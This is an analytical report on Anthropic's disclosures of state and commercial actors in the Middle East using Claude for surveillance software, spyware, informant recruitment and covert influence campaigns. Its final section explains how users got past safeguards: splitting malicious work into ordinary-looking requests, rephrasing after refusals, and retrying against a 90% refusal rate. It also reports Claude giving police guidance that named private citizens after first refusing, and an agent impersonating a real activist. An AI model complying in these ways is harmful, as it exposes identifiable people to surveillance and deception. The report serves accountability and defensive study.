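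Arman is case-management software, the kind of program a court or hospital uses to keep each person's records together. Each file held the person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action". Anthropic did not describe what officials entered there, but the label suggests that they also used the files to decide what to do about people.

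The larger organisation had Claude build a web interface for Arman, the screens where staff read and fill in the files, using the source code of the part of Arman that handles the data. Outsiders would not normally have that code, so this is strong evidence that the organisation worked for the state. Anthropic also found evidence that senior Iranian officials had assigned tasks and that the units vetted candidates for official positions. It did not name the agency behind the units, but its phrase "paramilitary domestic security entities" would fit the Basij militia or another part of the Revolutionary Guards.

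Both units also independently asked Claude to fix the same technical faults and awkward features in Arman. They used Claude much like a help desk, which suggests that the provinces got little support from whoever ran the system.

#### 6,388 people in a year

The larger organisation claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, or about 17 a day. It may have exaggerated to impress its superiors, and Anthropic did not report checking the number. A "profile" could be a long dossier or a few lines in a database. Some of the people may have been candidates for official jobs rather than suspected opponents.

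The organisation also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, which would take one person more than five working weeks to read at five seconds each. The method, social-network analysis, maps who replies to, mentions or reposts whom and finds the accounts that connect the most people. It produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

Such a map shows who gets attention, which is only a rough guide to their opinions. A reporter who quotes every side can end up near the centre, and so can a government supporter who argues with everybody. Anthropic did not name the 39 accounts or report what happened to their owners.

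#### The prayer-times add-on

The Qom unit used Claude as its "engineering department", in Anthropic's words. The unit's main product was an add-on for the Firefox browser named *al-Najm al-thāqib*, "the piercing star", a phrase from the Quran. The add-on looked like a tool for checking prayer times, but it collected the identities of people on major social networks.

A browser add-on is a small program that runs inside the browser and, with the right permissions, can read open pages. If the user is logged in to a social network, the add-on can copy names, photographs and lists of friends that a stranger can't see.

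Anthropic wrote that a member of the unit used the add-on to gather identities in bulk. This suggests that staff ran it in their own browsers. If so, the disguise may have been meant to fool Mozilla, which makes Firefox and checks add-ons for malicious code. The disguise would also work on ordinary Iranians, who might install the add-on for the prayer times and expose everyone they were connected to. The published description fits both uses.

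The add-on was valuable because Arman keeps files on named people, but critics of the government often post under false names. Several of the unit's other tools addressed the same problem. One tried to find the person behind a messaging account, another matched phone numbers to names, and a fake web page collected national identity numbers. Once the unit knew who was behind a pseudonym, it could add the account to that person's file. The unit also had a bot meant to silence chosen targets by sending Telegram large numbers of complaints about them.

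Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but helped with much of the software. The bans ended that help after the unit had already started using the add-on.

### Spyware aimed at Iranians

The actor behind GTG-30006 used free Claude accounts to develop spyware, web pages to spread it, and phishing pages that imitate login screens to steal passwords. The actor split the work into small requests that each looked like ordinary web development.

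Some of the pages posed as tools for getting around internet censorship. Others carried the branding of a Persian-language news outlet that the actor had invented. Iran blocks many foreign websites and apps, so many people look for ways around the blocks. Those people are more likely than average to read or write things the authorities dislike, so offering fake tools helped the actor select targets.

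The pages were designed to deliver malicious content only to visitors whose internet addresses were in Iran. Security researchers abroad would have seen nothing wrong. Iranians already using a working VPN would also have been spared, because they would have appeared to be in another country. The people exposed were those in Iran who were still looking for a working VPN.

The main program, for Windows computers, recorded what a person typed while Telegram was open, took screenshots and copied passwords saved in the browser. An Android app uploaded the phone's contacts, messages and media. The actor also designed tools to copy whole mailboxes from Microsoft 365. That office service is used mostly by organisations, so the intended targets may have included employees of companies or institutions as well as private individuals.

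Anthropic called the user "an Iranian threat actor" and said the tools were for domestic surveillance, but it reported no link to a government body. Criminals also steal passwords, but the censorship-themed bait and the focus on Telegram conversations fit political surveillance better than theft. An independent developer could still have built the tools hoping to sell them to the authorities.

According to Anthropic, the actor used Claude to build and test the tools rather than to run live operations. The number of victims, if any, is unknown. Still, the actor used Claude for free to assemble spyware for computers and phones, web pages to spread it and a way into office email, which together require expertise that few programmers have.

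### Matching cars to phones

The GTG-30005 user worked on state software that included a mass-surveillance platform. The platform combined automatic licence-plate recognition with the interception of mobile phone identifiers, and Claude helped design some of its components.

Cameras can read the plate of every passing car, and a vehicle registry supplies the owner's name, but neither shows who is inside. Phones regularly transmit identifying codes so that the network can find them, and a receiver near the road can record those codes. On a busy street, hundreds of phones may be in range, so detecting a phone and a car together once is weak evidence that the phone is in that car. If the same phone and car pass several points together, the phone's owner is probably in the car.

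With enough cameras and receivers, the police could find out who attended a protest or who regularly travels with a known activist. They wouldn't have to suspect anyone beforehand, because the system would record everybody's movements and they could search the records later.

Anthropic did not report that the platform was operating. A system like this also needs cameras, receivers and access to official registries, which Claude cannot provide.

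The same user built tools to analyse a private Telegram group with 244 members. Software can quickly show who talks to whom in a group that size, which has too many possible pairs of members for an analyst to check by hand. The user had a copy of the group's messages that was made the same day. Since the group was private, the copy probably came from a member, an informant or a seized or hacked device. Anthropic did not identify the group.

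### A commercial platform, apparently for Gulf customers

In June 2026, in the GTG-54009 case, Anthropic banned an account whose user was building a surveillance platform to sell. Anthropic attributed the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace or someone acting for the company. The platform profiled social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region.

The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time. Claude returned each author's likely location, political leaning and demographic group, with a confidence rating. The platform's six groups were urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. The platform also sorted diaspora members into supporters and opponents of the government.

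The categories are crude, since a young cleric from a village who now lives in Hamburg would fit four of them. The confidence ratings don't solve this, because they are also the model's estimates. A company measuring opinion about a soft drink could tolerate many such errors, but if a security service uses the same results to decide whom to investigate, each error puts someone wrongly under suspicion.

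The results went into briefings in formal Arabic, written to look like official government documents. The briefings scored the mood of different Gulf nationalities separately and recommended messages to counter unwelcome opinions. Anthropic inferred from the material that the customers were probably in the Gulf, but did not name any. A Gulf government that bought the platform could have used it to watch its own citizens as well as Iranians.

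The user also had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for invented people, some of whom supported the Iranian government and some of whom opposed it. Anthropic counted more than 255 synthetic accounts and thought the user was stockpiling them for later use. But its technical notes described handles in a "synthetic training corpus", which suggests that the user had invented at least some of them as training data for the sorting software.

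#### The 2023 investigation of S2T

*When your "friends" spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023), an investigation for the journalism network Forbidden Stories, had already described a confidential 93-page S2T brochure. It was among more than 500,000 documents that hackers had taken from the Colombian military. Rueckert traced the brochure to S2T by matching its graphics and technical terms with those on the company's website.

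| | The brochure, according to Rueckert | The 2026 account, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling | Combines social media, facial recognition and location data from phone apps | Sorted posts by location, demographic group and political leaning |
| Fake accounts | Befriend targets and spread chosen talking points | More than 255 prepared, none known to be in use |
| Phishing and spyware | Links that install malware and can switch on a device's camera | No evidence |
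| Customers | Clients in Singapore and Israel; possible ones in Turkey, Bangladesh, India, Sri Lanka and Malaysia | Probably Arabic-speaking, in the Gulf |

The brochure promoted the tools for use against terrorists, cybercriminals and "anti-government activists". One of its diagrams showed how to pick targets from a database of known activists. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Rueckert that this kind of information-gathering is a first step towards breaking into accounts or devices. She also linked it to arrests, beatings and torture.

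Anthropic wrote that its findings "independently corroborate" the 2023 investigation, which is partly true. A sales brochure may promise more than the company can deliver, but Anthropic saw somebody actually building the profiling system. It could not confirm the later stages, which are the most intrusive, and it did not publish how it had connected the account to S2T. If it relied partly on the resemblance to the brochure, that resemblance can't also count as independent confirmation.

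S2T did not respond to Rueckert's requests for comment in 2023, and it doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the 2026 allegations. A former employee told Rueckert anonymously that the firm had long offered both states and private clients active methods of getting information from targets. Rueckert also found an Israeli company, KS Process and Software, that shared an address and a phone number with S2T and may have been reselling its technology. A KS brochure described using fake accounts to join the closed groups of a Turkish party's opponents.

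A vendor can sell one platform to several governments, including some that could not have built it themselves. The early ban was therefore more valuable than one would expect from the small number of accounts, unless the vendor continued with another AI model.

### Recruiting informants in Syria

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in northwestern China. Some fought in Syria's civil war, and Uyghur fighters joined the new Syrian army after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The Chinese government regards their units as terrorist organisations.

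The operator in GTG-14010 wanted informants who could report on those units. Anthropic said the operator worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic. With Claude's help, the operator held conversations over several days with people in Syria who might have access to the fighters, and offered to pay for information.

Software separate from Claude copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then turned the messages into records in Chinese, worked out which accounts on different services belonged to the same person, and picked out people who might be open to an approach. Signs of this openness included money trouble, separation from family and disillusionment with the cause.

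Claude drafted the opening messages in Syrian dialect and translated the answers as they arrived. The operator also had it play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and psychological effect. This check was weak because Claude was reviewing its own Arabic and the operator couldn't tell whether it was right. People in Syria did answer, so the messages were at least good enough to start a conversation. Anthropic did not report that anyone agreed to become an informant.

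The operator also noted which people still had family in Xinjiang. Chinese police may be unable to reach someone in Syria but still able to reach a parent or sibling in Xinjiang. *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate* (2026) describes threats against relatives in China as a specific feature of how Beijing monitors its citizens and diaspora abroad. Dirks, Aljizawi and other researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats to civil society, submitted it to Canada's refugee board.

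Anthropic pointed out that only someone working with China's domestic security services could act on this leverage, but it judged only with low confidence that the operator was a state security contractor. The operator had also drafted bids and brochures to sell surveillance systems to Chinese government offices, as a contractor would.

The operator used Claude to gather information about armed units of foreign fighters in Syria, which is ordinary espionage, but also to locate Uyghur businesses there and monitor Uyghur journalists abroad. The plans against the journalists, particularly those at the *Uyghur Post*, included mass complaints to social media platforms and a campaign to discredit them. Claude declined several requests, including some for help with covert interrogation.

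### Less labour, the same targets

In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026), a commentary for the website Just Security, Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen called on AI companies to do more against repression across borders. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the online community anoni.net, they argued that digital repression used to depend on linguists, trained analysts and software engineers, and that AI can now do part of their work.

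The cases from the Middle East support this argument. Claude did the Qom unit's programming, much of the larger Iranian organisation's analysis, and translation for the operator in Syria. According to The Next Web, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the news outlet Axios that governments were "automating parts of the job". He said AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without changing whom governments target. Cheaper surveillance can still reach more people within the same groups, as in the profiling of Israelis.

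These operations needed access that Claude did not provide. Iranian officials had the identity records, someone had to get into the private Telegram group, and only the Chinese state can put pressure on families in Xinjiang. A private person with the same AI model could build similar software but would have far less data to put into it.

News coverage tended to attribute all the surveillance to states. An AFP story in Al-Monitor, *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026), referred to "state-sponsored surveillance operations", and Sam Sabin's Axios article was headlined *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). That description fits the two units that used Arman, but it is less certain for the spyware developer, whom Anthropic did not connect to any agency, and for S2T, a company whose customers in this case are unknown.

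According to anoni.net's summary, the Citizen Lab researchers acknowledged that the cases reflect what one company could detect over a short period, and that nothing in them shows the surveillance led to physical attacks. They also wanted AI companies to warn the people such operations target. Google and Apple already notify users whom they believe state-backed attackers have targeted, but the people in these files may never have used Claude, so Anthropic may have no way to contact them directly. The researchers therefore proposed warning whole communities, in languages their members understand. As of 8 November, anoni.net had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

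## Which governments and movements used Claude for covert influence campaigns?

Anthropic linked covert influence campaigns that used Claude to officials of the UAE, to three Iranian state propaganda bodies and to the MEK, an exiled group that wants to overthrow Iran's government. In each campaign, the users had Claude write material that seemed to come from somebody else, such as an independent activist, an American research institute or a Sudanese human rights group. Anthropic had little evidence that any campaign reached a large audience.

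| | UAE (GTG-84002) | Iran (GTG-34001) | MEK (GTG-84006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | UAE government officials, with "high confidence" | Three state propaganda bodies | People linked to the MEK and its political front, the NCRI; central direction likely but unproven |
| Method | Fake accounts, a front group, ghost-written UN testimony, files on critics | Official material rewritten to look independent; false claims credited to Western institutes | A cloned activist's account, profiles of Iranians, AI-generated spokespeople |
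| Intended audience | UN bodies, European politicians, social media users | Iranians and foreigners, in six languages | Iranians at home and abroad |
| Breakout Scale | Category Three | Category Three | Category Two |

### Abu Dhabi, the Brotherhood and Sudan

The rulers of Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates, direct the UAE's foreign policy. They have long treated the Muslim Brotherhood as a threat to hereditary rule because it wins followers through mosques, charities and elections. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the UAE jailed dozens of people it accused of belonging to al-Islah, the Brotherhood's Emirati offshoot.

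The UAE also pursues alleged Brotherhood members abroad. In January 2025 it added 11 people and eight British-based companies to its terrorism list over supposed Brotherhood ties, Middle East Eye reported in *UAE urged to remove 11 political dissidents from 'terrorist list'*. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) described the 11 as political dissidents and their relatives, and said the authorities gave them no notice or due process.

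The Brotherhood does have influence in Sudan. Omar al-Bashir, who ruled from 1989 to 2019, took power with the help of an Islamist movement that grew out of the Brotherhood, and Islamists from that era have fought on the army's side in the current war. Emirati diplomats raise these links openly. In February 2026, the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad (2026) quoted a UAE representative telling a UN council that the Sudanese side accusing the UAE had avoided accountability for its own links to extremists, particularly the Brotherhood.

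In its *Statement by the UAE Assistant Minister for Security and Military Affairs* (2025), the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs denied that the UAE arms the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the army's enemy. In a later statement, the ministry said the International Court of Justice had confirmed that the allegations were baseless when it dismissed Sudan's case against the UAE. But the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether the UAE had armed the RSF.

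A week before Anthropic published its findings, the UN's fact-finding mission on Sudan reported that private entities, intermediaries and recruiters in countries including the UAE and Colombia had helped get weapons, personnel and training to the RSF, according to *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026), an AFP story in Al-Monitor. As AFP summarised it, the finding was about private networks rather than the Emirati government.

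Because the UAE is accused of arming one side, its criticism of the other is not persuasive. The covert campaign made much the same argument about the Brotherhood as the UAE's diplomats did, but through people and organisations that appeared unconnected to the UAE.

### One operator and five lines of work

Anthropic traced the Emirati campaign to one account with a single operator, who ran Claude on a private platform under the persona "Deadshot". Language models don't normally retain information between conversations, so the operator used a "doctrine" file to give Claude the same mission in hundreds of sessions. The mission was to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally" through coordinated work in the region and on both sides of the Atlantic. The operator could then supply a topic, and Claude would turn it into a briefing, report, speech or list of targets that fitted the doctrine.

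The work had five parts:

- about 300 fake influencer accounts on social media
- a front group that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation
- testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council
- files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists
- dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan

These parts could support one another. The front group could publish a report, the fake accounts could spread it, and a speaker in Geneva could cite it as the finding of an independent organisation. Anthropic said the operator ran all five lines at the same time and coordinated them, but it gave no example of a document that went through all three steps.

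#### The accounts and the front group

The operator funded and centrally coordinated the network of accounts. An internal report called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset", but the word must have referred to the appearance of independence. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted nearly identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists, linking the Sudanese Brotherhood to regional instability. Outside researchers can look for this kind of repetition, so the posts are easier to check than most of the campaign.

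The front group published human rights reports that Anthropic described as "state-authored". A Swiss identity is useful for this because the UN's human rights bodies meet in Geneva and many advocacy groups have offices there. Copying an existing organisation also helped the front group look established, since anybody who looked up the name might find the real organisation's work. The real organisation risked losing credibility if people associated it with the reports.

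#### The UN testimony

The Human Rights Council is a body of 47 states that examines abuses around the world. Accredited non-governmental organisations can also speak at its sessions, usually for a minute or two. The operator wrote complete statements for two named people at the Council's 62nd session, in mid-2026, and used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation to make them look like independent local witnesses.

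The operator also barred both speeches from mentioning the UAE. Defending the country would have made listeners wonder who had sent the speakers. Anthropic wrote that the testimony served "a party to the Sudan conflict", which may mean the RSF or the UAE itself.

It is unclear whether anyone delivered the speeches, because Anthropic contradicted itself. Its overview of trends in influence operations mentions "ghost-written testimony delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but its account of the case says it could not confirm that any of the testimony had reached its intended audience. The second statement is safer to rely on because it comes from the detailed account and addresses the question directly. The UN keeps video of the Council's public meetings, so someone with the drafts could compare them with what the speakers said, but Anthropic did not publish the drafts.

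Sergie (2026) wrote in *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood*, for the news site Semafor, that the testimony was "to be used at the UN", which leaves open whether it was used there. Adam Abkar Issa, a columnist for the Sudanese site Sudanile, went further in *عندما يصنع الذكاء الاصطناعي .(الحقيقة)* (2026), whose headline describes a digital forgery campaign that turned into a UN platform.

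#### The files on critics

The operator picked out 18 of the European Parliament's 720 members for close study. Lobbyists also keep notes on lawmakers, and a file can help someone tailor an argument as well as find material for an attack. Anthropic called the files "detailed personal files" and the lists "targeting lists", but did not describe their contents or how the operator had chosen those members.

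The purpose of the dossiers on the Special Rapporteurs is easier to infer. The rapporteurs are unpaid independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints to investigate a country or a theme. They cannot impose sanctions or bring charges, and their influence depends largely on their reputation for impartiality. A dossier that made a rapporteur look biased could weaken a critical finding without rebutting it. Anthropic called the documents "counter-accountability dossiers" and again could not confirm that they had reached their intended recipients.

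### The link to UAE officials

Anthropic published two pieces of evidence for its "high confidence" link to UAE officials. The doctrine file named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work, and the operator prepared several documents for direct delivery to such officials.

This shows whom the operator was writing for, but it doesn't prove that the officials asked for the work. A consultant hoping for a contract might also address a proposal to a minister. The money spent on 300 accounts and the hundreds of sessions make a speculative project less likely, and Anthropic may have had account details it did not publish. Still, the title of its case study calls the operation "UAE-directed", which is stronger than the "linked" in the text. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be careful. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, owns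 a stake in it, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

Neither the UAE, the UN nor the Swiss authorities seem to have replied publicly to Anthropic's allegations. The UN's silence is the most surprising, because the campaign targeted its experts and one of its meetings. If the two speakers did speak, an inquiry by the Council could ask them who wrote their statements.

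The UAE's wider position on Sudan hasn't changed. In October 2026 the Emirati diplomat Lana Nusseibeh was a candidate for UN Secretary-General, and Human Rights Watch's *EAU : La candidate au poste de Secrétaire générale de l'ONU* (2026) criticised her for continuing to deny the UAE's role in serious abuses in Sudan and Yemen. Her candidacy gives the UAE a reason beyond the war to care about its reputation at the UN.

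### Three Iranian propaganda bodies

The three accounts in GTG-34001 belonged to people working in or for established state institutions:

- The Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO) is part of the culture ministry and works through cultural attachés abroad.
- The Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a province in the northeast, ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad.
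- The Bina Cultural Observatory belongs to another state body, the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

The evidence of who was responsible is stronger here than in the Emirati case. The users named their institutions, locations and roles in conversation, and their documents carried official branding. Anthropic also found public sources that confirmed the positions of several of the people involved, including a director-level official at Bina. These details would be hard to fake consistently, and users would have little reason to try in private conversations with a chatbot.

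#### Propaganda as a duty

All three users tied their work to a state doctrine, *jihad al-tabyin*, or "explanatory jihad", which treats producing propaganda as both a religious and a strategic duty. They also spoke of a "soft war", meaning shaping opinion in Iran and abroad without military force.

The users chose to hide their institutions' names, which the doctrine does not require. The ICCO user explained this choice by saying that cultural attachés ought "not to be the narrator, but the director". Foreign readers are likely to discount a statement from an Iranian embassy but may take the same argument more seriously from a local writer.

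Claude did much of the office work behind this effort. The users had it write campaign plans, operating manuals, descriptions of invented personas and schedules for promoting each post. For the ICCO, it helped produce a portfolio of nine international influence projects and a full organisational plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Not all of this was deceptive, since planning a state funeral is ordinary government work, but it suggests that the user had brought Claude into the institution's everyday work.

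#### From security bulletin to popular opinion

The Mashhad office ran a content operation it called Manjanegh, or "Catapult", which spanned several provinces and used dozens of activists. The activists repackaged public reports from Iran's security services under personas with no visible tie to the services, then paid to promote the results on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, including some tied to the Revolutionary Guards. A reader who saw the same claim in several places could easily mistake it for a widely held opinion when it had come from a single official bulletin.

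Across the three operations, the users worked in Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and they had a broader plan for 20 languages. These languages would let them reach Muslims in South and Southeast Asia as well as readers in Latin America. However, the channels that Anthropic described as sharing the content were on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service, and served Persian readers, so the foreign campaign may have been mostly a plan.

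The targets included the Bahá'í, a religious minority that the Iranian state persecutes. The users also compiled databases of foreign officials and Iranian opposition figures. An account on Threads directly attacked the news outlet Nawapress.

#### False claims from Western institutes

During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the Bina user's campaign attributed false claims to three American research institutes: the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Brookings and RAND. Anthropic did not disclose what the claims said. The technique works because a pro-Iranian statement is more convincing if it seems to come from an American institute. Readers could check the institute's website, but most people who see a post never look up its source.

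The same user wrote messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson. Anthropic listed this among cases of impersonation, so the spokesperson apparently had not requested the messages. If the Guards had approved them, the messages would have been closer to ordinary press work.

CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, a study of Iranian narratives on the social network Bluesky, concluded that Iran was competing effectively for Western opinion even as it lost on the battlefield. That conclusion covers Iranian propaganda as a whole, and the success can't be credited to these three accounts, whose known audience was mainly domestic.

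### A cloned activist and the MEK

The MEK-linked campaign published propaganda and also impersonated a real activist. The users had an AI agent clone the activist's personal Telegram account and told the agent, in Persian, that it was now that person. Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to learn their writing style. The users then held live political conversations through the account with the activist's contacts, some of them inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knew, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved.

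Impersonating a trusted person saves the months it takes to win confidence with an invented persona. The contacts already knew the activist, so they presumably told the account things they would not have told a stranger. This was riskier than they knew, because Iranian courts have sentenced people to death over links with the MEK.

#### Profiles of Iranians

The users analysed 51,944 archived messages from the conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted the people they found by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. Anthropic thought they probably wanted to tailor messages to each group.

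An arrest history can help a campaigner find people with a grievance against the government. That history and the notes on what each person believed would also be valuable to the Iranian police if they obtained them. The people in the files had no say in whether the MEK compiled them.

On one occasion, the impersonation accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same time. The aim may have been to spread the story quickly, but a friend who heard it from several of those contacts would also have had more reason to believe it.

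#### Spokespeople who don't exist

The campaign also had a public side. To promote the ten-point plan of the NCRI's president, Maryam Rajavi, the users created animated avatars that looked like average Iranians and spoke Persian, and concealed that AI had made them. They also ran networks of Instagram accounts whose first posts avoided naming the Mojahedin so that readers would mistake the posts for neutral news.

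The users also targeted the group's rivals in the opposition. They spread a fabricated video attacking a member of the Pahlavi family, which ruled Iran until 1979, and promoted the slogan "Neither Shah Nor Sheikh". In most of their Persian output, they replaced "Woman, Life, Freedom", the slogan of the 2022 protests, with "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". The change is small enough that the new slogan could pass for a protesters' variant, but "resistance" is also in the NCRI's name.

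#### How central was the control?

The accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, but their users followed the same methods through a shared agent called "Viktor". The agent's workspaces stored long-term memory files with banned words, approved sources and advice on avoiding detection. One user loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into the agent's memory as "strategic base data" for the others. As with the "Deadshot" doctrine file, users did not have to explain the mission each time, and the agent could keep producing content without someone directing each session.

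At least four of the people involved worked for official NCRI media. Anthropic also found an approval committee, a review process that ran from content correctors up to managers, frequent references to the MEK's leadership, and the recurring phrase "per our contract". It concluded that the work was probably assigned centrally, but could not verify how much control the leadership had. There is good evidence that NCRI employees took part, but not that Rajavi or other leaders knew about the cloned account.

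Neither the MEK nor the NCRI seems to have responded publicly. The allegation has reached Persian-speaking audiences through Radio Farda, the Persian service of the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Its story *گزارش آنتروپیک از نقش هوش مصنوعی در عملیات تبلیغاتی و امنیتی* mentioned the network in its summary alongside the cases linked to the Iranian state.

Others besides the MEK are also suspected of spreading covert messages against Iran's government. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) described a separate network of more than 50 fake X profiles that used AI-generated material to urge Iranians to revolt. Its activity appeared to be at least partly synchronised with an Israeli military campaign. Iranians reading about politics online could therefore encounter disguised propaganda from their government, from an exile group and from people apparently coordinating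 with a foreign army.

### How far the campaigns spread

Anthropic's ratings of reach are hard to compare. It put the MEK-linked campaign in Category Two because the material appeared on several platforms but mainly through the NCRI's own outlets and supporting accounts. It put the Emirati campaign in Category Three, and the only reason it gave was that the activity ran on several platforms. By that reasoning, both campaigns could have had the same rating. Anthropic said it would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy to rate the Emirati campaign higher, and it had no such evidence.

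The case for placing the Iranian campaign in Category Three is stronger, because Anthropic saw channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards share its content. But those channels were already sympathetic, and the Mashhad office was paying for promotion on some of them. Their posts are evidence that the distribution system worked, but they don't show that the propaganda persuaded anyone new.

Across all its influence cases, Anthropic found that most content drew little or no genuine engagement and that state media reached the widest real audiences. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic got a Category Four rating because a radio station broadcast its material daily and local news outlets carried it. The NCRI also has satellite television and shortwave radio, which might reach many Iranians, but audience figures for a banned broadcaster are hard to establish.

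Social media companies can measure part of what Anthropic can't see. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta removed a separate Iran-linked network that used AI, and that about 79,400 accounts had followed at least one of the network's Instagram meme pages. Its operators posed as Americans and proposed working with politicians and news outlets, but none agreed.

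BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul technology company behind GTG-84005, used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia with about a thousand fake X accounts, a false news site and voter profiles for all 222 constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. The company's dashboards showed engagement in the millions, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic rated the campaign Category Two.

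The Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published, measures how widely material spreads in public, so it is a poor measure of the more targeted work in these cases. Testimony in Geneva needs to influence only a few diplomats. The cloned Telegram account could do serious harm by deceiving one person in Iran, but a private conversation would score very low on the scale.

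## What did Claude's safeguards stop, and what did they let through?

In the Middle East cases, Claude refused many requests that were openly about spying, malware or weapons, but it did a lot of work for the same people when a task looked like ordinary programming, research or writing. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, but some users already had working software by then.

### From regional blocks to bans

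The first safeguard is regional blocking. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Iran, Yemen or China, so the block should have stopped the rocket group, the Iranian security units, the Iranian propaganda bodies and the operator who approached people in Syria. But users hid their location and, in many cases, the purpose of their work. The block didn't apply to the Istanbul company or S2T, because Anthropic offers Claude in Turkey, Israel and Singapore.

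AI companies also differ in which countries they support. OpenAI's list includes Yemen, so somebody in Sanaa could register with OpenAI without pretending to be elsewhere.

Once a user has access, Claude may still refuse a request. It judges the request in the context of the conversation, using what it learned in training. Classifiers can also block requests, and because they are separate from the model, Anthropic can update them without retraining Claude. In the Yemeni case, Anthropic wrote only that its "safeguards" had blocked requests, which could mean refusals, classifiers or both.

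The next safeguard is Anthropic's investigators, who get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, according to *Threat Intelligence*, the company's outline of how the team works. They can compare an account's sessions over weeks, which a filter checking a single message can't do. Internal investigations uncovered the Yemeni, Emirati and MEK-linked activity.

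Bans and the sharing of findings come last. The table shows what Anthropic reported for each case. "None reported" means that Anthropic mentioned no refusal, though Claude may still have refused some requests.

| Case | Refused or blocked | Got through | Findings went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemeni weapons group (GTG-87001) | Many requests | Guidance and control software | Public- and private-sector partners |
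| Naval handbooks (GTG-30005) | None reported | Handbooks; parts of a surveillance platform | Government authorities |
| Profiles of people in Israel (GTG-30004) | None reported | Profiling tool; work on malware | Not stated |
| Iranian security units (GTG-34007) | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Much of the surveillance software | Not stated |
| Iranian spyware developer (GTG-30006) | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Spyware and phishing pages | Public- and private-sector partners |
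| S2T (GTG-54009) | None reported | Sorting of social media users; invented personas | Partners that track surveillance vendors |
| Uyghurs in Syria (GTG-14010) | Covert interrogation; fake personas on a large scale | Profiles, recruitment messages, translation | Not stated |
| Iranian propaganda bodies (GTG-34001) | None reported | Campaign plans, personas, posts | Industry and research partners |
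| MEK-linked campaign (GTG-84006) | None reported | Impersonation of an activist; profiles | Not stated |
| Emirati campaign (GTG-84002) | None reported | UN testimony, dossiers, front-group reports | Industry partners |
| Istanbul company (GTG-84005) | Several requests, some only in part | Fake-account platform; false dossiers | Not stated |

### How much a refusal prevents

The spyware case is the only one with a refusal figure. Anthropic wrote that Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. It did not say how many such requests there were, so the figure could be a rate over hundreds of requests or a count of ten.

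A 90% refusal rate also protects less than it seems to, because people can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer wouldn't make a complete spyware kit. But the safeguards also performed less consistently on smaller tasks in later sessions, which gave the developer an easier way to get help.

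In the Syrian case, Claude declined to help with covert interrogation or to create fake personas in bulk. But it helped the operator work out which real people were short of money or separated from their families, and then helped write to them. This was arguably more dangerous, because it immediately affected identifiable people. The refusals seem to have depended more on how alarming a request sounded than on how much harm it could do.

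Some users rephrased a request until Claude accepted it. Claude identified one of the Istanbul company's documents as material for political defamation, but the user negotiated milder wording and kept building the same thing. In a case from China, Anthropic reported that Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control".

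Refusals and blocks can still help Anthropic find larger problems. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic's investigators followed up and found a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from unsupported countries. Anthropic did not say whether blocked requests also led it to the Yemeni group.

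### Harmless tasks in harmful projects

A survey drone and a guided rocket both need software that estimates position from imperfect sensors. A programmer who asks Claude to fix an error in that software may send only a few dozen lines of code, and those lines could be identical in both projects. Much of the code in the Iranian surveillance software could also appear in harmless projects. Hospitals, for example, need web pages where staff can open a person's file.

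A filter that checks one request at a time can't tell these projects apart, because they differ only in the user's other sessions, in who the user is, or in things the user never typed. Anthropic made this point about a Russian buyer of military goods, whose price enquiries and supplier searches each looked ordinary.

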